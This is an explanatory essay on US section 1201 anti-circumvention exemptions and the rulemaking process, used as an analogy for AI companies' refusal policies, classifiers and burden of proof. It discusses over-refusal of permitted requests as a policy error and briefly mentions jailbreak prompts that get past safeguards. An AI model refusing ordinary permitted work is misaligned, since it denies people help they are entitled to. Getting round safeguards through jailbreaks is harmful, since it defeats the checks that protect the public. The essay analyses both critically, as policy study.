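# Exemptions to the US ban on breaking digital locks, and what they teach about AI refusal policies

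## The ban on breaking digital locks and the refusals of AI models

Section 1201 of title 17 of the United States Code makes it illegal to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work. A digital lock (lawyers say "technological protection measure") is encryption, a password or another control on access to a film, book, song or computer program. Congress enacted the section in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular groups of works and uses from the ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Film professors, security researchers and people who repair tractors rely on these exemptions.

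AI companies face a similar design problem. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude decline certain requests by default, including requests for attack code or help with dangerous pathogens, but some people have good reason to make such requests. The companies therefore need exceptions, and someone has to decide who gets them and on what terms. The Copyright Office has made similar decisions in public since 2000, and the petitions, objections and its written reasons are on file.

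### What section 1201 forbids

Under subsection (a)(1) of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, the official text of this part of copyright law, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. Circumvention means decrypting, bypassing, disabling or otherwise getting past the lock without the copyright owner's authority. A lock "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, a person needs some information or process that the owner has authorised in order to get in. A lock that meets this test qualifies however weak it is, so the scrambling on DVDs still counts even though a Norwegian teenager helped to crack it in 1999.

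The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), a plain-language guide, divides digital locks into access controls, which keep people out of a work, and copy controls, which stop them from reproducing it or performing it in public. The ban on circumvention covers only access controls, so breaking a pure copy control does not violate it, though the copying that follows may infringe copyright. A companion ban on supplying circumvention tools covers both kinds of lock. In practice, the distinction often doesn't help users, because one lock can control both access and copying. The lock on DVDs does this, so anyone who breaks it to copy a scene has also broken an access control.

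Copyright infringement is a different wrong from circumvention. A person infringes by doing something with the work that the law reserves to its owner, such as copying it or performing it publicly. The law allows defences to infringement, above all fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes like teaching, criticism and research. Circumvention concerns only how the person gained access to the work. The Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests*, a report from New York University's centre on innovation law, describes it as a stand-alone violation, one that a person commits even when the reason for breaking the lock is legal. Congress did add, in subsection (c), that nothing in the section affects defences to infringement, including fair use, but this does not obviously make fair use a defence to circumvention.

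Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether breaking a digital lock must be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and some infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft for its users. The exemption process makes more sense under the Ninth Circuit's reading, because people with lawful purposes would have little need to ask for exemptions if a lawful purpose were enough to excuse breaking a lock.

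### A professor, a DVD and forty seconds of film

Suppose a film studies professor owns a thriller on DVD and wants to put forty seconds of it in her lecture slides to show students how the editor built a chase. She can play the disc without a problem because her DVD player holds licensed keys and decrypts the film with the copyright owner's authority. But the slides need a video file, which an ordinary player can't make, so she runs a program that decrypts the disc without that authority and saves the forty seconds.

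A court would consider her copying and her decryption separately. For the copying, it would weigh the four fair-use factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much she took, and the effect on the market. Her case is strong because she took a short extract for teaching and the studio lost no identifiable sale. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, however, fair use is no defense to the decryption. She broke an access control without authority, and she did so before she copied any of the film. She could have filmed the screen with a camera without violating section 1201, though the picture would have been worse.

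The ban does not apply to her if she stays within the conditions of a temporary exemption, which covers college and university faculty who use excerpts of audiovisual works for educational purposes. The Register recommended renewing it in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Library of Congress (2024) put the resulting regulations into force on 28 October of that year. The exemption appears again in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, which lists the requests received by August 2026.

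The exemption covers only breaking the lock. Congress barred people from using an exemption as a defence against any other copyright claim, so if the professor posted the whole film online, she could not defend an infringement suit by citing her permission to decrypt it. She needs an exemption to break the lock and, separately, fair use to copy the clip.

### The permanent exemptions

Congress also wrote exemptions into the statute itself, in subsections (d) to (j), and these never expire:

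- **(d) Libraries, archives and educational institutions**, if nonprofit, may get into a commercially sold work solely to decide whether to acquire a copy.
- **(e) Government**: law enforcement, intelligence and official security work, including work by contractors.
- **(f) Reverse engineering**, to make an independently created program work with other programs.
- **(g) Encryption research**, on flaws in the encryption that protects copyrighted works.
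- **(h) Protection of minors**: a court may take into account that a component's sole purpose is to keep children from material on the internet.
- **(i) Personal information**: a user may disable a feature that collects data about her online activity without conspicuous notice or a way to refuse.
- **(j) Security testing** of a computer, with the authorisation of its owner or operator.

Subsection (d) doesn't help the professor, although it names educational institutions. It only lets them look at a work before deciding whether to buy it, and she already owns the disc and wants a clip from it.

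Subsections (f), (g) and (j) appear to cover much of what engineers and researchers want to do, but their conditions exclude much of it. Under (f), a person's sole purpose must be to identify the elements of a program that she needs for interoperability, meaning the exchange and mutual use of information between programs, and those elements must not already have been readily available to her. Congress had in mind someone writing a new program, and a mechanic who gets past a lock in a tractor's software to read a fault code is not writing one. Subsection (f) also applies only to computer programs, not to films or books.

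The exemption for encryption research under (g) has a longer list of conditions. The researcher must have obtained her copy lawfully, the circumvention must be necessary to the research, and she must have made a good-faith effort to get authorisation first, which means telling a company that she plans to look for flaws in its product. A court would also consider whether she studies, works or has suitable training in the field, how she shared her findings, and whether and when she notified the copyright owner. The research must also be about encryption, so the exemption doesn't cover someone looking for a mistake in an insulin pump's dosing software, however valuable the result.

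That researcher would look to (j), which comes closest to ordinary security work. If she buys the pump, she can presumably authorise the testing herself, but she needs the county's consent to test its voting machine and the hospital's to test its network. The factors in (j) also favour private disclosure. A court considers whether she used what she learned solely to promote the security of the owner or operator, or shared it directly with the developer. A conference talk that warns every other hospital fits neither description well. Because a court weighs these factors only afterwards, she can't know the result in advance. Neither (g) nor (j) applies if the act breaks another law, and both name the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. Before she can rely on either exemption, she therefore has to be sure that she complies with a second, notoriously uncertain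 law.

The Copyright Office came to think these subsections needed changes. Its *Section 1201 Study*, sent to Congress in June 2017, found the basic framework sound but recommended expanding the exemptions for security and encryption research and adding new ones for assistive reading technology and device repair. In the meantime, users had turned to the temporary exemptions. Those the Register recommended renewing in 2024 include exemptions for good-faith security research, several kinds of repair, and jailbreaking, which means removing a manufacturer's restrictions so that a phone or television can run other software. Few people would have spent months petitioning for these exemptions if (f) and (j) had been adequate.

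### The fail-safe, and the exception Congress did not write

Congress expected the ban to block some lawful uses. The House Commerce Committee, which proposed the recurring review, called it a "fail-safe" mechanism, and the phrase stuck. The ban took effect two years after enactment, which left time for a first review in 2000. In each review, known as a triennial rulemaking, the Librarian must determine whether the ban is harming people's ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to within the next three years. A class is a group of works, usually narrowed by the type of use or user, such as film excerpts for teaching rather than films in general.

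The statute sets out what the Librarian must examine:

- the availability of copyrighted works for use;
- their availability for nonprofit archives, preservation and education;
- the ban's effect on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
- the effect of circumvention on the market for the works;
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

Those who want an exemption must provide the evidence for it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round. If they succeed, the ban does not apply to users of the exempted class of works for three years.

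Congress could have chosen a simpler rule that made breaking a lock lawful whenever the use that follows is lawful. That rule would have covered the professor, the mechanic and the researcher, along with people whose needs nobody had thought of in 1998. The argument against it is that Congress wanted owners to feel safe enough to release their works in digital form, even though digital technology lets anyone make near-perfect copies quickly and in huge numbers. Under a general exception, everyone who broke a lock could claim a lawful purpose, and the owner would have to litigate each case after the copy was already circulating. With exemptions for specific classes of works, the argument takes place beforehand and in public, and owners and users can both look up the result. The drawback is that anyone whose lawful use fits no class must give it up, break the law, or wait for the next round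 of exemptions, which may not cover it either.

Critics have doubted that the fail-safe was ever fit for its purpose. *Catch 1201*, a legislative history and content analysis of the 2000 and 2003 proceedings, found that people seeking exemptions mostly argued from policy goals such as fair use, while their opponents raised jurisdictional, procedural and definitional obstacles. The Register read the law much as the opponents did, and on several points she told petitioners to take their concerns to Congress. The study concluded that she had made the proceeding hostile to the users it was supposed to protect.

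That evidence covers only the first two rounds, and the number of exemptions has grown since. The Librarian granted two in 2000, and the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024. That year the U.S. Copyright Office stressed that a denial is not a judgement on the merits of an activity and means only that the petitioners had not met the statutory standard. It again suggested that Congress legislate for some of the needs it could not meet. A tenth round is now under way. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption for which the Office received a petition, except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew serious opposition and must now go through the full process.

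### How an AI model comes to refuse

The company that runs an AI model decides what the model should decline, and no statute requires most of these refusals. The company can stop a request at several points, which work quite differently.

Suppose a user asks for working code that exploits a publicly known flaw in a common web server, for which a patch exists. The user might run the computers of a small hospital and want to check that the patch worked, or might be looking for unpatched hospitals to attack. The message may be identical in both cases. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer would serve a legitimate purpose and a harmful one equally well.

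The company's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do, might forbid attacks on other people's systems and allow tests that the owner has approved. The policy cannot by itself prevent violations, but like a contract, it gives the company grounds to act against a customer who breaks it. The model specification is a written account of how the model should behave, which the company uses in training and evaluation. It applies the same judgement to the model's answers. For this request, it might direct the model to explain the flaw and the patch to anyone, but to write the exploit only where the context suggests authorised work.

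Refusal training turns written guidance into behaviour. Trainers give the model many requests and reward the responses that fit the specification, whether those are full answers, partial answers or refusals, and the training process adjusts the model's internal parameters accordingly. The model acquires tendencies and does not look up the rule each time, so a change of wording can change the answer. People exploit this with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to withhold.

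Many companies therefore put separate classifiers around the main model. These are usually smaller models that read the user's message, or the answer as it is generated, and score it for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks. The system blocks any exchange that scores above a set threshold, whatever the main model was going to write. As a last layer, outside the conversation, the company can check who holds the account, what organisation they belong to, and whether their earlier requests form a suspicious pattern. It can use these checks to restrict access, or to extend it through a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that the company withholds from the public.

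These layers can conflict. A specification may permit the hospital's request while a classifier blocks it. The administrator sees only that no answer has come and can't tell which layer was responsible.

### Two ways to be wrong

A system that sorts requests can answer one it should have declined, which is harmful compliance, or decline one that the policy permits, which is over-refusal. Crude ways of reducing one error increase the other. For example, a model that refuses every request never complies harmfully, but it is useless.

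Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for exploit code, of which 100 come from attackers and the other 9,900 are permitted by the policy. Suppose also that the requests differ enough in wording for a classifier to catch 90 per cent of the attackers' requests while wrongly flagging only 2 per cent of the rest. The classifier would block 90 of the attackers' requests and let 10 through. It would also block 198 legitimate requests, so more than two-thirds of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. This happens because attackers are rare, even with a classifier that most engineers would be pleased with.

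Whether refusing a type of request is justified depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the share of requests that are malicious, *H* the harm from answering a malicious one, and *B* the benefit of answering a legitimate one. If the company cannot tell the senders apart, answering everybody is better than refusing everybody when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*. If 1 per cent of requests are malicious, refusing everybody is better only when the harm is more than 99 times the benefit. The harm from an exploit for a flaw that most people have already patched may well be below that threshold. Instructions for spreading a lethal virus would do enough harm to justify refusing everybody even if only one request in a million were malicious. To do better than either blanket rule, the company has to learn something about the sender that isn't in the text of the request.

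Neither definition covers one kind of mistaken refusal. If the policy forbids giving anyone exploit code, a model that refuses the hospital is behaving as the company intended, and any fault lies in the policy. The professor without an exemption is in the same position as the hospital. More accurate training can fix over-refusal, but helping people the rule leaves out requires changing the rule.

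The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows, with the major difference that an AI company writes, applies and enforces its own rules.

| Part | Section 1201 | AI refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Ban on circumventing access controls | Default refusal of a type of request |
| Scope of the permission | Class of works, narrowed by use or user | Permitted category in the usage policy or model specification |
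| Conditions | Limits in the exemption, such as a lawfully acquired device | Limits in the policy, such as the system owner's consent to a test |
| Proof of eligibility | No check beforehand; the user defends her claim if someone sues | The user's own account of her purpose, or a check on her account |
| Expiry | After three years, unless renewed | Usually no fixed date; the company revises when it chooses |

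## Asking for an exemption: who must prove what

A new exemption takes about sixteen months to obtain, from the notice that opens a round to the rule that closes it. Most of that time goes to collecting evidence, which the Copyright Office leaves to the exemption's supporters and opponents. The Office then decides based on what they submit.

### From notice to rule

| Stage | Ninth round | Tenth round |
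|---|---|---|
| Notice of inquiry | 8 June 2023 | 9 June 2026 |
| Petitions for new exemptions due | 25 August 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Notice of proposed rulemaking | 19 October 2023 | 28 October 2026 |
| Supporters' comments due | 22 December 2023 | 7 December 2026 |
| Opponents' comments due | 20 February 2024 | 22 February 2027 |
| Replies due | 19 March 2024 | 22 March 2027 |
| Public hearings | 16–18 April 2024 | Spring 2027 |
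| Commerce Department agency's written views | 24 September 2024 | No date yet |
| Register's recommendation | 18 October 2024 | No date yet |
| Librarian's final rule | 28 October 2024 | Expected October 2027 |

The U.S. Copyright Office invites petitions in its notice of inquiry. On a short form, *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), the petitioner describes the works she wants to access, the devices or services that hold them, her purpose, the kinds of people who need access, and the barrier in their way. A few plain sentences are enough. She doesn't have to draft a regulation, and the Office tells her to save her legal argument and evidence for the comments.

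At this stage the Office rejects only petitions for exemptions that the law could never allow. It would reject a request to sell lock-breaking tools, for example, because the Librarian has no power to lift the ban on selling them. The Office sorts the remaining petitions into proposed classes, grouping those that overlap so that people with a common interest can argue jointly. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investor newsletter, reports that the Office grouped 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes in the current round. The notice of proposed rulemaking lists these classes and the questions the Office particularly wants answered. The Office may redraw the classes as evidence comes in.

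Three rounds of written comment follow, and the U.S. Copyright Office limits who may file in each. In the first, supporters must present their complete case and all their evidence, and people who take no side may also comment. Only opponents may file in the second. In the third, supporters and neutral commenters may reply but cannot raise new issues or add new evidence, so a supporter who leaves out her best example in December cannot use it in March. Each submission can run to 25 pages per class, plus supporting documents and video.

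The Office holds online hearings on whatever it still finds unclear. In April 2024, 41 people from 19 groups spoke over three days, according to the Librarian's final rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Office then sent written questions about two of the classes and held three private meetings with participants, who had to file summaries for the public record.

The Register must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA officials question witnesses at the hearings and send the Register their written views on every proposal. She must consider those views but can disagree with them.

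Finally, the Register sends the Librarian a written recommendation with proposed regulatory text, and the Librarian issues the rule. In 2024 the Librarian had ten days to consider the recommendation. The Engelberg Center calls this last step "largely pro forma" and counts one time that a Librarian reversed the Register. That was in 2010, when the Librarian kept an exemption that let blind readers use read-aloud software on ebooks, although the Register had found the supporters' evidence insufficient.

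### The legal test

The U.S. Copyright Office divides the statutory test, whether the ban is harming noninfringing uses of a class of works or is likely to within three years, into four requirements:

1. The class includes at least some works under copyright.
2. The proposed use is noninfringing, or likely to be.
3. The ban on circumvention causes the harm to users.
4. Users are suffering that harm now, or more likely than not will suffer it within three years.

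The first requirement is rarely a problem, since almost all software and film is under copyright. The second is harder to meet. Showing that a court might plausibly call the use fair isn't enough, because the Register applies no "rule of doubt" in the petitioner's favour. She doesn't require a directly matching precedent, but she won't use the rulemaking to extend fair use law. This disadvantages new kinds of use, because courts rule on fair use when someone is sued over a use, and no such case arises if a lock prevents the use.

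The causation requirement excludes harms that come from something other than the ban, such as a distributor's decision to stop selling a film or a change in how libraries lend. If a professor can't get a documentary because nobody sells it, permission to break locks won't help her. The Register relied on this requirement in 2024 when she recommended against an exemption for research on AI systems.

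Congress wanted harmful effects to be "distinct, verifiable and measurable", and its committee reports ruled out mere inconvenience and isolated cases. Requests for access to films on DVD failed this test in 2000 and 2003, when teachers could still buy many of the same films on videotape. In 2006 film and media professors asked for the same access and persuaded the Register that videotape was too poor for teaching students about colour and composition. She recommended a narrow exemption for classroom compilations.

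The standard for future harm is less clear. Under one committee report, predicted harm can justify an exemption only in extraordinary circumstances, on evidence that is "highly specific, strong and persuasive". The Office quotes that passage but then says harm must be more likely than not, which is a lower standard. A petitioner who can show only future harm would be wise to prepare for the stricter standard.

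The five statutory factors come in when the Register weighs the harm. The fifth is a catch-all for anything else the Librarian considers appropriate. In the case of the professor who wants forty seconds of a thriller for her lecture, the other four would work roughly like this:

- **Availability for use of copyrighted works.** Can she get a good enough clip some other way, perhaps from a licensed service or by recording the screen? The Register would also consider whether studios release more films because locks protect them.
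- **Availability for nonprofit archival, preservation and educational purposes.** Her university is a nonprofit, and what matters is whether teachers like her can use the films they need.
- **Effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research.** This is her strongest factor, particularly if other teachers have dropped lessons for want of clips.
- **Effect of circumvention on the market for the works or their value.** Studios could argue that decrypted films would leak, or that teachers would stop paying for licensed clips.

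The statute doesn't assign weights to these factors. The Register balances the harm that petitioners have identified against the harm an exemption would do, and she can sometimes justify an exemption by narrowing the class it covers. For example, an exemption for using forty seconds of a film in a lecture threatens the market much less than one that lets anyone use whole films.

### Who has to bring the evidence

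Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. The party with the burden of production must present evidence, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the rulemaking, the Register decides by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. She applies that standard to the record as a whole, so in principle it doesn't matter who supplied a fact, and the Office can add facts of its own.

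In practice, the people who want the exemption bear both burdens. They must produce the evidence because, the Office reasons, they know most about the uses that the ban prevents. They also lose if the evidence is evenly balanced, since the ban stays in force unless the record shows that the conditions for an exemption have been met.

For renewals, the Office reverses much of this. A petitioner who wants an existing exemption readopted unchanged writes a paragraph or two and signs a declaration, based on personal knowledge, that the need continues and nothing material has changed. Opponents must then identify new legal or factual developments that undermine the old record, and speculation doesn't count. In the ninth round, six comments opposed renewing four exemptions, and the Office found that none of the comments met this standard.

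The dispute over medical devices shows what kind of evidence can send an exemption to full review. In the ninth round AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, filed its objection to the repair exemption late. The Register noted that she didn't have to consider late comments and recommended renewal. AdvaMed objected again in 2026, this time with sworn declarations from device company executives. As Gayed recounts, it argued that the software used to service a machine is a different work from the software that runs it in the clinic, behind a different lock, and that manufacturers sell access to the service software separately. The Office found that this "may cast uncertainty" on the old record and sent the exemption to full review. AdvaMed only had to raise enough doubt about the record to move the burden back to the repairers, without proving that the exemption was wrong.

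The repairers' evidence varied in detail. The Office set aside one renewal petition, from Crothall Facilities Management, because it consisted of two brief sentences. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, described a repair in which a lock kept it from getting the software keys it needed. That left a choice between the manufacturer's service at an inflated price and a machine that didn't work. This account is more useful than a general statement that repair is important, because it is evidence both that the lock caused the problem and that the result was more than an inconvenience, which are two parts of the test.

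In 2021 FloSports, a sports-streaming company, petitioned for an exemption related to recording livestreamed sporting events. Its petition contained the information the Office had asked for, including the works, the locks, the lawful uses and the harm. But FloSports did not take part in the decisive stage, the comment round some months later. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, filed a supporting comment that 230 named people also signed. The Office still found the proposed class "insufficiently clear" and declined to recommend it. The Engelberg Center reports that the Office did not seek more information itself.

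It is hard to say that the Office misapplied its rules. Petitions are short by design, opponents need a full case to respond to, and 230 signatures show support for an idea but not what people would record or why copyright law would permit it. But the Office could have asked FloSports a few questions before giving up. As it was, nobody learned whether the exemption would have been justified.

### An office that weighs but does not investigate

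The Copyright Office accepts that it has the authority to gather facts itself. According to the Engelberg Center, it doesn't do so, and it sees its role as balancing the public's interests against those of rights holders, without representing the public. If no volunteer comes forward, nobody argues the public's side. In the ninth round, for example, nobody petitioned to renew an exemption that let players with physical disabilities use alternative video game controllers, so the Register did not recommend renewal.

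The Office has reasons for its restraint. An official who helps one side build its argument and then judges it will not look impartial to the other side, and evidence submitted through public comment is open to rebuttal. The Office also has to expect lawsuits. A group of device makers sued over the medical repair exemption, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that courts can review exemption rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unreasoned or unsupported agency decisions. The court left the merits of the exemption for the lower court to examine, according to the trade publication DOTmed. Gayed reports that the challenge failed on 1 September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit affirmed its dismissal.

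None of this prevents the Office from investigating. It could publish what it finds and let both sides respond, and a court could review those findings along with everything else. The better objection is that the Office may not have enough staff to investigate every petition that offers little evidence.

A more radical complaint is that no official should hold this power. Matthew Green, a computer security professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer who had designed a device for editing protected video, sued the government in 2016 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They argued that people often have to break a lock before they can publish research or comment on a film, so the ban restricts a great deal of lawful speech. They also argued that the triennial rulemaking makes speakers ask an official's permission in advance,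 as a censor's licence would. American courts are deeply suspicious of such "prior restraints".

In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. In 2022 it refused to suspend the law while the case continued, reasoning that the law targets what circumvention code does, not what it expresses. In 2024 it upheld the law against the broader challenge. A court will strike down a whole statute for restricting too much speech only if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and the plaintiffs had not shown that. The court also rejected the claim that the rulemaking was a licensing scheme for speech, because the Librarian makes general rules about classes of works and doesn't vet what any particular person wants to say. People whose own speech the ban blocks can still challenge its application to them. The ruling establishes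 that Congress may run the system this way, but not that the system serves lawful users well.

Congress may also change who grants exemptions. H.R. 6028, sponsored by Representative Morgan Griffith, would transfer that power from the Librarian to the Register. The president would appoint the Register, subject to Senate confirmation, while congressional leaders would choose the Librarian. Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by voice vote on 8 June 2026 and that it would need enough bipartisan support in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Journalists had reported no Senate vote by early December.

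The bill comes after President Trump fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025 and then tried to fire the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who sued. The Supreme Court has refused to let the administration remove her while the lawsuit proceeds, as Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now* reports. Supporters of separating the Copyright Office from the Library say that much of the Office's work is executive. EFF objects that the Library's mission of providing access to knowledge is a counterweight to the copyright industries, and that those industries would lobby hard over each presidential nominee (Mullin, 2026, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*).

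Librarians have overruled the Register only once, so giving her the final decision would probably change few exemptions by itself. Making her a presidential appointee would matter more. Under the bill, she alone would manage the proceeding, judge the evidence and issue the rule, and users who failed to persuade her would have no second official to turn to.

### Should the user justify the permission, or the company the refusal?

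An AI company must also decide who has to prove what when it writes exceptions to its refusals. It can refuse a type of request until users show that they need an answer, as section 1201 requires of people who want an exemption. Or it can answer until its own staff show that answering does too much harm.

The Copyright Office puts the burden of production on petitioners because they have better access to the evidence. With AI refusals, the same reasoning would often put that burden on the company. Suppose a model refuses a hospital administrator's request for exploit code. She can explain her purpose and prove that she runs the servers and has the hospital's approval to test them. She might also document the harm the refusal caused, such as a patch she couldn't verify for a week. But she doesn't know how many other administrators the model refused that week, or how many people sent the same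 request and then attacked someone.

The company can gather much of the evidence about its refusal rule by reading samples of refused conversations, looking for accounts involved in attacks, and measuring how often the model refuses legitimate requests. It can also test whether the model's answer helps an unskilled attacker more than material already on the web does, which is equivalent to the causation requirement. If it doesn't, refusing prevents little harm. So the user should have to produce evidence about herself, and the company about its rule.

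Who should lose when the evidence is unclear depends on the stakes, as does the choice between answering everybody and refusing everybody. Under a preponderance standard, a company permits a type of request once the case for it is more likely sound than not. That is right only if the loss from a wrong permission equals the gain from a sound one. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the company should be 90 per cent sure before it permits the request. If the loss would be a ninth of the gain, 10 per cent is enough, and users should get the benefit of the doubt.

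When someone asks for help spreading a lethal virus, the burden of proof should stay on them. The company shouldn't have to wait for distinct and measurable harm before it refuses, and evidence from tests that the model could help should be enough. For ordinary requests about medicines, locks or old software flaws, the company should have to justify its refusal. It should meet the standard the Copyright Office applies to opponents of renewing an exemption, who can't rely on speculation about misuse.

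A company that only considers the complaints it receives will also miss most of its mistakes. When a chatbot refuses a request, people usually rephrase it or try another product. Few will write a petition, let alone return months later with evidence. A two-line complaint from a nurse may be the only one the company receives about a bad rule. The Copyright Office would set it aside for lack of proof, but the company can check its logs to see whether she is right.

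## Writing the conditions: the security research exemption

Once petitioners have proved a need, the Register has to word the exemption, and people who took no part in the hearings have to work out whether it covers them. The exemption for good-faith security research shows how the wording can go wrong and how a drafter can fix it. The Copyright Office has written five versions since 2006, and the record explains most of the changes.

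### From music CDs to any computer program

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs with a copy-protection program called XCP, which installed itself on the listener's computer and hid its own files. Malicious software could then hide in the same way. J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, had found problems with the program weeks before they became public, but delayed publication while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA.

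The Librarian adopted the first security research exemption in November 2006. The Sony BMG discs were a likely reason, according to the legal blog Filewrapper. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, noted that the Librarian had never before defined exemptions by particular uses and groups of users.

The exemption covered recordings on CD whose digital locks "create or exploit security flaws or vulnerabilities" that compromise personal computers. The researcher's sole purpose had to be testing, investigating or correcting "such" flaws, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, a later notice that reprints the text. Read literally, the exemption did not protect a researcher who broke a lock and found no flaw, even though breaking the lock was often the only way to check.

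The next version fixed that problem. Researchers had asked for an exemption for written works, recordings and films on personal computers whenever the lock created a security flaw. Failing that, they wanted one for video games, and this narrower exemption is the one they got. The Register had solid evidence about one product, a copy-protection program for games called SafeDisc. It came with Windows XP and contained a serious flaw.

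The text recommended by the U.S. Copyright Office (2010) allowed "good faith testing for" flaws, so it still protected a researcher who looked and found none. She also had to use the results primarily to promote the security of a computer's owner or operator. Tom's Hardware reprinted the text in *It's Now Legal to Crack Your PC Games*, a headline that overstated what the Librarian had allowed players to do. The 2012 rule contained no security research exemption.

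In 2015 a group of academics won an exemption for computer programs in general, but only on consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and certain medical devices. The medical devices had to be implants or their monitors, and no patient could be using them. A researcher could test a pacemaker on her bench, but apparently not a bedside infusion pump, since it is not an implant.

Researchers also had to wait a year, except for work on voting machines, which gave the agencies that regulate cars and medical devices time to prepare. That is why CircleID (2016), an internet industry site, reported in November 2016 that people could now legally hack cars in good faith. The definition of good-faith research it quoted required a "controlled environment", and the research could not violate any other applicable law.

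Researchers returned in the next round to challenge six of the limits. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2018) lists them: the restriction to certain devices, the limit on using the findings, and the requirements of lawful acquisition, sole purpose, a controlled environment, and compliance with other laws. The Acting Register, Karyn Temple, removed the device restriction and loosened the controlled-environment requirement.

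She dropped the device list because the researchers had brought better evidence. They gave many more examples of research the list had prevented in the 2018 record than in the 2015 record. Some of the systems they wanted to test, such as those that run a building's heating and doors, are not things a person can buy and take home. She added a second route for these, which requires the researcher to get authorisation from the system's owner or operator.

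She also deleted the word "controlled", which researchers had called ambiguous and could have read as requiring a laboratory. The new text requires only an environment designed to avoid harm.

The Justice Department's computer crime section helped the researchers' case by sending the Office an unsolicited letter after the hearings. The section supported ending the restriction to consumer devices and said it would not object to removing the controlled-environment condition. NTIA wanted to remove the conditions on sole purpose and use of the findings as well. Temple kept those two because she thought the researchers had not shown that either one was preventing lawful work.

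The condition that research not violate other laws remained. A researcher who violated the federal hacking statute while testing her own device would be liable under that statute and would also lose her exemption, so the copyright owner could sue her for breaking the lock. The permanent exemptions for encryption research and security testing carry the same risk.

In 2021 the Register recommended removing the condition. The new text still names the hacking statute, but as part of a warning that the exemption is no defence to liability under other laws. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2021), the Justice Department supported the change. In 2018 the department had wanted to keep the express reference to the statute.

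The Register made the same change that year to the exemptions for vehicle repair and for patients' access to their own medical data. But a new exemption, for investigating whether a product misuses free software, requires that the circumvention break no applicable law. The petitioners had agreed to that condition, and it's hard to see another reason why someone checking a router for unlicensed code should face a stricter rule than someone checking it for security flaws.

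### The current text, condition by condition

The law firm Finnegan reports that in 2024 the Register recommended renewing every exemption that someone had petitioned to renew, so the 2021 wording still applies.

To look for dosing errors in an insulin pump, a researcher might buy a used one, of a model that thousands of patients wear, and get past the lock on its software.

The researcher must have acquired the pump lawfully, so a thief doesn't qualify. For a system she can't acquire, such as a hospital's network, she needs permission from its owner or operator. This excludes people who break into a stranger's network and call it research. She doesn't need permission in either case from the company that wrote the software, which may well prefer that nobody examine it.

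The condition can still stop honest work. Voting machine makers sell mainly to election authorities, so a researcher may have to wait until a county sells off its old machines. An operator who suspects that a system is insecure can also refuse permission for that reason. Requiring researchers to own their copies of the software would have been worse, because manufacturers often license software without selling it. The Justice Department advised against that requirement in 2018, and Temple found too little evidence that researchers generally do own their copies. The condition as written is the easiest of all the conditions to check before the test, because the researcher can produce a receipt or a letter.

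Her sole purpose must be good-faith security research. The exemption applies the word "solely" both to breaking the lock and to accessing the program. This condition is meant to exclude people who use research as a pretext, such as a competitor who copies the dosing software and runs a token security test.

But people rarely act for only one reason. Our researcher may also want a publication, a reward from the manufacturer, or a good exercise for her students. A technician who notices a flaw while repairing a pump did not set out to do research. The definition doesn't settle such cases, partly because it is circular, defining good-faith research as, among other things, good-faith testing. Nobody can check the researcher's purpose beforehand except by asking her. Afterwards, a court could infer it from her notes, her messages, and what she did with the software.

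Some researchers wanted the text to mention privacy research explicitly, such as studies of whether an app leaks personal data. The Register read the definition generously and said this was unnecessary, because the exemption is not limited to particular kinds of security flaw.

She must also work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep's transmission on a busy highway in St Louis, with a journalist at the wheel. He had agreed to take part, but the drivers behind him had not. The demonstration convinced many people that cars were vulnerable, but this condition should prevent tests like it.

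Some flaws show up only under real conditions, such as when a pump is exchanging data with dozens of other devices, and a cautious researcher may avoid testing for them. The words "designed to" give her some protection if a careful set-up fails, because a court applying them would look at her precautions. A colleague or an ethics board could review her plan in advance, but could learn only later whether she followed it.

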